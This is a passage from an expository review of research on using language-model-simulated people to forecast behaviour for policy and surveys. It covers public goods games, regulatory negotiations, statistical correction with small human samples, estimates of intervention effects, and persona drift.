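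GPT-4o mini might have remembered the published results, so Sreedhar and colleagues also ran a new test. They showed some simulated players sentences such as "we are family" and others sentences such as "I want to profit", which had changed people's generosity in a different game. The first group contributed 65% and the second 30%. This suggests that the model can apply a finding to a new game, but there are no human results for that game to show whether the gap is the right size.

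Over five rounds, contributions fell from 75% to 55% in the "Teamwork Game" and rose from 30% to 45% in the "Taxation Game". Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the effect of the name wore off, as similar effects do in people. But the average across both games hardly changed (from about 52% to 50%), so these simulated players, like Teo's Qwen models, did not reproduce the decline in real players' contributions. These percentages are based on the money players started with. Players had more by the fifth round, so they may have been giving a smaller share. The missing decline matters more than the effect of the name for a scheme that has to last for years.

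### The cost of an optimistic forecast

Suppose a town asks 10,000 residents, each with $100 to spare, to contribute to a flood barrier. It forecasts their generosity with GPT-4's estimate for the standard dictator game, 42.4%, but they give 30.6%, as real dictators did. The shortfall is

*10,000 × $100 × (0.424 − 0.306) = $118,000*

The town expected $424,000 but receives $306,000. If it has already signed contracts for the full amount, it has to find more than a quarter of the money elsewhere.

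This example shows how serious an error of that size can be, but it is not a prediction of what would happen in a real town. In a dictator game, the dictator divides money that an experimenter has just handed over, does so only once, and gets nothing in return for giving. The residents would give their own money, would benefit from the barrier, could find out whether their neighbours had paid, and might be asked again the next year. Some of these differences would raise contributions and others would lower them, so even the human figure of 30.6% could be far from what residents would give.

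Subtracting 12 points from every forecast wouldn't help either, because the size of the error varies. In the dictator games where players could also take money, GPT-4's forecast was 34 points too high. Capraro and colleagues tested several possible predictors of the error's size, including the length of the instructions, whether the participants were students, and whether the experiment took place in an English-speaking country. None of them predicted it, so a planner can't tell in advance how large a correction a forecast needs.

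Capraro and colleagues point out that many people cooperate only if others do, so a forecast that overstates selfishness could also do harm by discouraging people who would otherwise have contributed.

Even a simulation that gets the direction of an effect right can lead policymakers to adopt a policy that loses money. Suppose publishing the contributors' names would cost the town $100,000. If publicity raises contributions by 25 points, as in the simulation, it brings in $250,000. If it raises them by 6 points, as in the human studies, it brings in $60,000, and the town loses $40,000. Sreedhar and colleagues argue that simulations can help policymakers find out whether a policy works, even if they can't show how well. Knowing that a policy works is enough if it costs almost nothing, but for most policies, policymakers also need to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost.

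### Cheating, payments and unfair treatment

Real policies often fail because people do something the designers never thought of. Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether simulated people would also respond in unplanned ways. In one simulation, a professor announced rules for late homework to three students. The students never suggested cheating while the professor was in the same room. Once they had a separate room, they sometimes suggested it, most often when the professor refused late work and they also had a midterm and a difficult assignment.

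In another simulation, shoppers decided whether to return a shopping cart. Shoppers with "a child" still often returned it, but did so less often when the prompt specified a five-month-old, which implies that the parent can't leave the child alone.

In both cases, the researchers knew which behaviour to expect and changed the simulation until it appeared. They acknowledge that if every simulation needs its own adjustment, it will show only what its designers already expect. Someone testing a new tax relief, for example, would not know which loophole the simulated taxpayers were failing to find. The researchers think private communication and clear stakes may help in many settings, but they expect simulations to need many other additions that nobody has discovered yet.

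Simulated people can also respond too weakly to a policy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, asked simulated people and 54 real ones how willing they were to volunteer, donate, recycle and help in three other ways. Overall, GPT-3.5's simulated people were more willing than real people, GPT-4o's were similar, and Llama 3's were less willing. Financial incentives were highly effective for the real participants but had mixed effects on the simulated ones. Incentives reliably helped in all six situations only with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and even there the effect was smaller than in real people. Rules and penalties worked most consistently on the models, so a government that relied on these simulations might choose them where a payment would have worked.

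The same study also tested punishment. Participants saw someone divide $30 unfairly and could give up some of their own money to take away that person's share. Real people punished less often when it cost them more, but DeepSeek-V3's choices changed little with the cost. A town that used the model to predict whether residents would confront free-riders would get an overly optimistic answer.

Zhou and colleagues then made the policies unfair. When some simulated people got less recognition or reward than others for the same contribution, willingness to help fell by 25–32%. When the same task was a greater burden for some than for others, it fell by 19–23%. In a network of 104 simulated people, the researchers imposed the unequal burden on a fifth of them. By the tenth of 30 rounds, most of the 104 felt unfairly treated, and willingness to help also fell among those the policy had not affected.

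The 54 human participants did not take part in this test, so it doesn't show whether resentment spreads this way among real people, though it may well. GPT-4o played all 104 people, so if it reacts too strongly to what neighbours do, everyone in the network will overreact in the same way, whereas a real town includes people who don't notice or don't care. The test also measured what the simulated people said they would do, which often differs from what people actually do.

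### Negotiating a regulation

A different kind of failure appeared when simulated people had to agree on a rule. Andric distinguishes between a language model acting as a solver, which looks for the best move, and as a sampler, which produces the range of things people might plausibly do, including conceding late, misjudging their own strength and accepting a mediocre deal. A lawyer who wants negotiating advice needs a solver, but an official who wants to know how the negotiation might go needs a sampler. Assistant training mostly rewards good answers, so a model can improve as a solver without improving as a sampler.

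Andric had five agents negotiate limits on trading by banks. One agent played the regulator, and the others played two financial firms, a trade association and a public-interest group. In a second scenario, the industry was united, and a third was about whose electricity to cut in an emergency. Each negotiation worked as follows:

1. Each agent received a private brief with its goals in order of priority and the limits it must not cross.
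2. The agent whose turn it was read the last five turns and chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. It also gave a short reason.
3. The negotiation lasted at most 15 turns. The agents knew that the regulator would then decide whatever they had not settled.

A program used the last ten moves to classify how each negotiation ended. It recorded a consensus if at least 80% of those moves, and every move in the latest full round, were support or concessions. It recorded a compromise if at least 30% were concessions and at least two agents had made them. Otherwise, it recorded a failure to agree, and the regulator decided. Three concessions by two banks could therefore count as a compromise even if the public-interest group still objected.

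The agents negotiated under three conditions. They either simply replied, replied with the model's reasoning mode switched on, or kept a private notebook. The notebook had five headings, which the agent updated every turn: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. Each model negotiated 45 times per condition, with these results:

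| Agreements in 45 negotiations | Simple replies | Reasoning mode | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

(GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode.)

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. The reasoning mode changed how the agents negotiated but not the outcome. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn in every negotiation. DeepSeek's moves with reasoning varied much more. In the electricity scenario, at least one agent softened its position in 14 of 15 negotiations, and no two followed the same sequence of moves, but all 15 still failed, usually because one agent rejected a core demand to the end.

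A tester who read a few of the DeepSeek transcripts would probably find them realistic, because the agents argue, bargain and give ground. The fault becomes visible only when she compares the endings of many negotiations. If all *n* negotiations end in the same way, a standard estimate of the lowest plausible rate for that ending is

*n / (n + 1.96²)*

This gives 80% for 15 failures out of 15, and 97% for all 135 failures with reasoning. Real negotiations vary more. When American agencies invite the affected parties to negotiate a regulation before adopting it, the talks reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Andric does not treat that figure as the correct rate for his invented scenarios, but he knows of no documented setting in which every negotiation ends the same way.

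The notebook agents also fail to match human behavior, but they do so by compromising too often. With Gemini, 42 of the 45 negotiations ended in compromise, which is unlike any human record. Andric therefore uses the notebook only as evidence that agreement was possible, and does not recommend it as a fix.

It is unclear why the notebook worked. More space to write made little difference to DeepSeek with reasoning, which still failed in 43 of 45 negotiations. With Gemini, no negotiation reached agreement when agents had free-form private notes, notebooks that tracked other things, or a ready-made summary of who had softened and how much time was left. Raising the temperature did not help agents without a notebook either. But when Andric relabelled the original notebook so that it no longer mentioned concessions, all ten negotiations still ended in compromise. The agents apparently had to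 write down the state of the negotiation themselves, whatever the headings called it. Andric suggests, as an interpretation, that this helped them recognize when a deal was close, as a human negotiator's notes might.

### Was it rational to hold out?

The agents may have been right not to settle. They lost nothing by failing to agree, because the regulator would then decide. The prompt also specified that the decision would be "based on positions taken", which gave each agent a reason to hold firm.

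Andric replies with results from simple programmed negotiators that used no language model. Under the same rules, negotiators that conceded more readily as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations. Those that settled once others had moved enough reached agreement in seven. Negotiators that never conceded, or that mostly waited for someone else to concede first, never reached agreement. He adds that agents with notebooks settled under the same deadline, and that DeepSeek's agents would have had little reason to soften if they had decided to hold out.

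This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was in anyone's interest. Andric programmed some of the negotiators to concede, and the scenarios give no payoffs, so nobody can calculate whether conceding was worthwhile. However, simulated people do not have to act rationally. Parties to real American rulemaking also know that the agency will decide if they fail to agree, and some of them still reach agreement. If the models held out because it was the best move, they were looking for the best strategy when the task was to reproduce the range of ways real parties behave.

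The experiment does not yet include people playing the same scenarios, who might reach agreement in 10% of negotiations or in 60%. Without that comparison, researchers can use the results to rule out models that always produce the same ending, but not to identify one that produces the same mix of endings as people.

### What officials could conclude from such simulations

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to invite the parties to negotiate. The talks would cost $500,000, and an agreement would save $3 million in lawsuits. If the talks have a one-in-three chance of success, they save $1 million on average, which is more than they cost, so they are worth holding. A simulation without notebooks would put the chance near zero, and the agency would not hold the talks. Gemini with notebooks would put it at 96%, and the agency might plan its budget as if there would be no lawsuits.

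The same model can thus be far too stubborn or far too accommodating, depending on whether the prompt tells it to keep a notebook. Telling it to be less cooperative might improve a simulated customer, but it would be the wrong fix for agents that never settle. Both versions produce a mix of outcomes that no known group of people produces.

Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a system in which simulated stakeholders debate a policy. If they fail to agree, the system treats that as a result and explains it to the policymaker. This is sensible, because many real disputes have no solution that everyone accepts. But a policymaker can learn about a particular dispute from such a failure only if the same simulated stakeholders can settle easier ones. Without notebooks, Andric's agents failed to reach agreement both when the industry was united and when it was divided, on bank trading as well as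 power cuts.

Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that debate policy on behalf of individual people. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of those they represented, but they had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. People who left their agents on polite default settings could therefore lose out to those who told theirs to be difficult. In a study with 746 people, participants considered the process useful and fair, but most preferred to take part themselves. Prabhu recommends using such agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

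Documented government use of simulated people is more modest than forecasting contributions or negotiations. GovTech Singapore tried its message-testing tool Echo on a sample budget announcement about a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers raise low wages. A simulated small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden, while a simulated "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. These points are useful even if Echo can't be used to estimate how many Singaporeans would raise them. Echo bases its simulated citizens on transcripts of focus groups, so their objections draw on what real people have said.

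GovTech Singapore treats the simulated replies as hypotheses and wants officers to take them into focus groups with real people. It says the aim is to sharpen these groups, not to hold fewer of them. eWEEK warns that simulated consultation could gradually replace real consultation when budgets are tight, and may leave out the communities a policy affects most, because they are less visible in the data.

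## Checking simulated answers against a small human sample

A town that can't afford to survey 10,000 residents may still be able to survey 200. It could use their answers to train the model that simulates the other residents, or to correct the simulated result afterwards. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares these uses and recommends using most of the human answers for correction.

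### Correcting an average

Krsteski and colleagues call the correction rectification. It requires some people for whom both answers exist, because they answered the question themselves and a model also answered it from their profile. The average difference between the two answers is an estimate of the model's error:

*corrected average = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer)*

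Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated residents support a new tram line. In a sample of 200 real residents, 55% support it, compared with 68% of their simulated counterparts. The simulated answers overstate support by 13 points in this sample, so subtracting 13 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

That is close to the 55% the town would have got from the 200 people alone. The simulation adds only two points, because it predicts 68% support for trams among the 200 and 70% across the whole town. The correction allows for this difference, which may arise because the sample happens to contain a larger share of drivers.

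Whether those two points improve the estimate depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The variance of the corrected average, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, is

*variance of simulated answers / N + variance of (real − simulated) differences / n*

Here *N* is the 10,000 simulated residents and *n* the 200 real ones. More simulated residents shrink the first term, but only more real people shrink the second. Without the simulation, the variance would be the variance of the real answers divided by *n*. The correction therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real answers do. For the tram line, this depends on how many residents agree with their own simulated counterpart:

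| Residents who agree with their counterpart | Margin of error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 52% (what chance would produce) | ±9.5 points |
| 60% | ±8.6 points |
| 74% | ±6.9 points |
| 85% | ±5.1 points |

The 200 real answers alone have a margin of error of ±6.9 points. If the simulated answers match fewer than 74% of the real ones, the town would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation.

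Statisticians avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated answer in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which they choose to make the variance as small as possible. With λ at 0.3, the estimate for the tram line is 55% + 0.3 × 2 = 55.6%. If the simulated sample is very large and the weight is the best one, *n* real people give the same precision as

*n / (1 − r²)*

people would without a simulation, where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. With a correlation of 0.9, 200 people would be worth 1,053. But Tigre and Souto cite a correlation of only 0.20 from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, whose simulated individuals drew on 500 or more earlier answers from each person. At 0.20, 200 people are worth 208. If an interview costs $50, the simulation saves the town $400.

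### Prompting, training and correction compared

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three questions from American surveys. One asked roughly 8,500 people what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers used the answers to calculate average energy intake (1,766 kcal). Another asked 691 people whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age. The third asked 643 people how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

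Four small language models simulated the answers in four ways. The researchers then corrected the results with the answers of 100 real people. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value:

| How the models simulated people | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic traits | 56% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% |
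| Training on earlier answers from the same survey | 35% | 2.8% |
| Training on how 22 groups answered other survey questions | 86% | 3.5% |

Before correction, all four did worse on average than a crude baseline, which reused people's food intake from another day and picked random answers to the two opinion questions (24%).

The low errors after correction come more from the 100 real people than from the simulation. The best weights for the simulated answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. Precision improved by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case, where the estimate from 100 people became as precise as one from 114. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulated answers full weight, the estimate from 100 people was only as precise as one from 57 to 68.

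Individuals are hard to predict because people with similar profiles can differ widely. When the models predicted individuals' energy intake, their errors averaged between 815 and 1,418 kcal, a large part of what a person eats in a day. Among white women in their late sixties who weighed 60 to 70 kg and followed no special diet, real intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kcal, and nothing in the profile distinguishes these women from each other.

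Good predictions make a large difference to precision. In another test, people said how much money they would want to join a vaccine trial with a one-in-1,000 risk of a fatal disease. Simulated answers improved precision by less than 2%, while people's own earlier answers to the question improved it by 584%.

With 1,000 human answers to the food question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model makes smaller errors on answers it was trained on than on new ones. Training on human choices can make a model more humanlike, as it did with Centaur, but a company that uses all its human answers for training has none left to measure the remaining error.

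The correction can also make the estimate for one group less accurate while improving the estimate for the whole population. It shifts everyone's simulated answer by the same amount, although the model may be wrong by different amounts for different people. In the food survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### Looking human is not enough

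Many researchers use human data only to show that a simulation is realistic. Hullman, Broska and colleagues call this heuristic validation (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026). For instance, a researcher finds that simulated people behave like real ones in one trust game, then uses only simulated people to study trust in other situations. Better prompts or training may make the resemblance closer, but the researcher still has to assume it will hold in the new situations.

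Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions that would justify that assumption. The model's training text must not include the situations under study, because otherwise the model may reproduce a published experiment's results from memory. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each give $20 to a charity on average, but a model predicts $22 for Democrats and $18 for Republicans. The overall average is right, but the model shows a $4 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. High accuracy does not prevent this problem. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

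Researchers could rule out such errors only by collecting human answers in the new situation, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider heuristic validation suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

Rectification is a form of statistical calibration, which doesn't require the simulated answers to resemble human ones. A poor model makes the estimate less precise, or gets almost no weight, but it doesn't bias the result. The human sample must come from the same population as the simulated profiles, or the researcher must know how to reweight it, and the model must not have trained on it. The sample must also be large enough to measure the model's error reliably. Even when these conditions hold, any single estimate can be wrong by chance.

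The gains have been modest in other work too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. They ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For the town with 200 interviews, the answer is probably yes.

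### Deciding when to trust a consumer panel

Tigre and Souto propose three checks for a company that wants to use simulated customers, and rules for acting on the results:

- Do the simulated profiles cover the company's real customers? If reweighting 10,000 profiles to match them leaves the equivalent of fewer than 100, the company should abandon the panel.
- Do different language models rank customer groups in the same order? If the rank correlation is below 0.5, the results reflect the choice of model.
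- Within each group, do real answers rise with simulated ones? A slope of 1 is ideal, and Tigre and Souto accept 0.5 to 1.5.

The first two checks need no new survey, so a company can discover early that a panel is useless. But passing them doesn't show that the panel is accurate. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B all correctly predicted that Democrats feel warmest towards the Democratic Party, followed by independents and Republicans. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they put Democrats' own warmth at 90, 84 and 55, when the real figure was 73.

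A panel can also match real people on one task and fail on another. Tigre and Souto examined simulated copies of 2,058 Americans. When asked whether they would buy various groceries at given prices, the copies said yes 43.1% of the time and the real people 44.1%, and their answers had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was only 0.39 on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The copies were too rational on this task, and a test using only groceries would not have revealed this.

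Correcting a panel is harder than testing it because some people don't answer surveys. Tigre and Souto's correction requires a list of everyone the company invited, including those who never replied. It also assumes that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to reply, whatever their opinions.

Suppose only 45% of the town supports the tram line, but 60% of supporters reply to the survey and 40% of opponents do. Support among those who reply will be 55%. The town's corrected estimate would be 57%, 12 points too high, and a larger sample with the same reply rates wouldn't help. When Tigre and Souto hid real survey answers in a way that depended on the answers themselves, their corrected ratings of the two parties were off by more than five points out of 100. The 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

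### Predicting what an intervention will change

Someone choosing between two vaccination messages needs to know how much each would change people's minds, so the simulation must have effect fidelity. The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments that had almost 120,000 real participants. They predicted the effects by comparing the simulated answers under different conditions, then checked these predictions against the real effects.

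In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. Memorization can't explain the result, because the correlation was also high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

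But the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study. A health agency could use GPT-4 to pick the better message, but it would get only about half the extra vaccinations GPT-4 predicted. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone.

Language models also predict effects where there are none. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the human experiment had found none. Screening messages with such a model would seldom eliminate a good one, but might let most of the useless ones through.

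### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers often judge a simulation by how closely its answers match people's, because they don't yet know the effect they want to predict. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether this is a sensible way to choose a simulation.

They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 climate interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, or saw none. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do a task that paid for planting trees. Three small commercial models simulated every participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared them with two ordinary statistical models fitted to human answers:

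| | Language models | Statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3–26.1 points | 23.0–23.7 points |
| Average error in an intervention's effect | 8.7–9.4 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The answers were about equally realistic, but the language models' errors in effects were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

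Most of the error in predicting a person's answer comes from individual differences, which largely cancel out when researchers compare two big groups. The estimated effect of an intervention can still be wrong if the model makes different errors in the two groups. If it overstates support by five points with the intervention and understates it by five without, the estimated effect is wrong by ten points.

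Choosing a prompt for its realism can make the estimated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji first tried several prompts on people who had seen no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The most realistic prompt included the real answers of six similar people. In the full test, it increased the error in estimated effects for eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model first infer the person's values reduced the error in eight of the nine, but a researcher choosing by realism alone would not have reliably picked it.

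The largest errors were in tree planting, where people had to do something. The correlation between climate beliefs and the number of trees planted was 0.11 for real people, 0.39 in one model's simulated data, and 0.75 when that model was given the prompt about values. Simulated people act on their beliefs too consistently, much as they share only the claims they believe. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes do made the simulation more accurate for one intervention, made no difference for another and made it less accurate for a third.

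Li and Ji's results are compatible with those of the *Nature* study. A model can rank effects well and still get their sizes wrong, and the *Nature* experiments mostly measured what Americans said in surveys. Li and Ji also used cheaper models and studied only climate interventions, so the errors may be smaller with other models or topics. Together, the studies support using simulations to shortlist messages for a human trial, preferably when the aim is to change what people say.

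### One persona prompt, two different people

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment can also change the simulated person. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the two groups alike before treatment. A simulated experiment can give both treatments to the same persona, but the prompt specifies only a few traits, and the model fills in the others from the rest of the conversation, including the treatment.

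Lin and colleagues describe two health coaching agents that talk to the same simulated 30-year-old man. One discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model simulating him may respond as a serious athlete would. The other speaks more generally, and the model may respond as someone who rarely exercises. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person user drift. If the man is more satisfied with the second agent, that agent may be better, or the version of him it talked to may just be easier to please.

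They detect it by asking about things the treatment can't change, such as race or citizenship. The measure is

*half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answers*

If 60% of simulated users say they are Democrats and 40% say they are Republicans after talking to one agent, and the figures are reversed after talking to the other, the drift is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in surveys that began with a leading statement and in conversations with an agent that praised or criticized a book or film. They found substantial drift in most cases. Two of the weaker models drifted very little in the film conversations, perhaps because they infer less from context. More capable models may therefore drift more.

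Adding traits to the persona prompt helped if they were relevant to the experiment. Specifying region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased the drift at first, while adding answers to questions about the topic usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed as Lin and colleagues added traits, then stabilized. The study had no human results for comparison, so it doesn't show that the final estimates were more accurate. Some of the drift may also be genuine influence, since a leading statement can change how a real person describes their politics.

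Drift could make effects look larger or smaller, and might explain some of GPT-4's exaggeration, though nobody has tested this. Researchers can use human data to correct a simulated effect, just as they would a simulated average. Suppose a message raises support by 12 points in a large simulation. In a small experiment, it raises support by 5 points among human participants, while simulating those same participants gives an increase of 11 points. The corrected effect is 12 + (5 − 11) = 6 points.

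Estimating an effect takes far more people than estimating an average. With 100 people in each group, the human estimate of an effect has a margin of error of about ±14 points, and a simulation that predicts individuals poorly will hardly reduce it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several methods of correcting simulated answers with human data improve precision, and offer software for dividing a budget between human and simulated participants.

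### Beyond a single number

A correction applies only to the question and population that the human sample covers. The 13-point correction from the tram question doesn't apply to a forecast about bus fares, or about trams in another town. If the simulation exaggerates differences between demographic groups, as Smith found, moving every group by the same amount won't reduce them.

Correcting the simulated answers also leaves the simulated reasons unchanged. For *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 Indian women why they would or wouldn't buy three sunscreens. The simulated explanations sounded plausible but often repeated the product description. A manufacturer could therefore correct its sales forecast but still misread why women rejected a sunscreen, and lower its price when they disliked its texture.

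A small human sample can also miss rare kinds of people. If a chatbot can manipulate 0.2% of users, a random sample of 200 will probably include none of them. If the simulation left them out too, correcting it with that sample won't add them.

The right correction is harder to define for conversations than for surveys. A real and a simulated survey respondent answer the same question, so the difference between their answers has a clear meaning. But once a simulated customer accepts an offer that the real one refuses, the agent responds differently to each, and their later messages are no longer comparable. Restarting the simulation at each point in a real conversation, as Chen did with the matchmaking service, makes single replies comparable but doesn't show where a whole simulated conversation would have led.

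A developer can still correct a final result, such as the share of customers whose problem the agent solved, if real and simulated customers do the same tasks. The human conversations that researchers collected for τ-bench would allow this correction for the agents they tested. But if the developer changes the agent to ask customers to confirm every step, simulated customers may patiently confirm while real ones leave, and she would need new human conversations to measure the difference.
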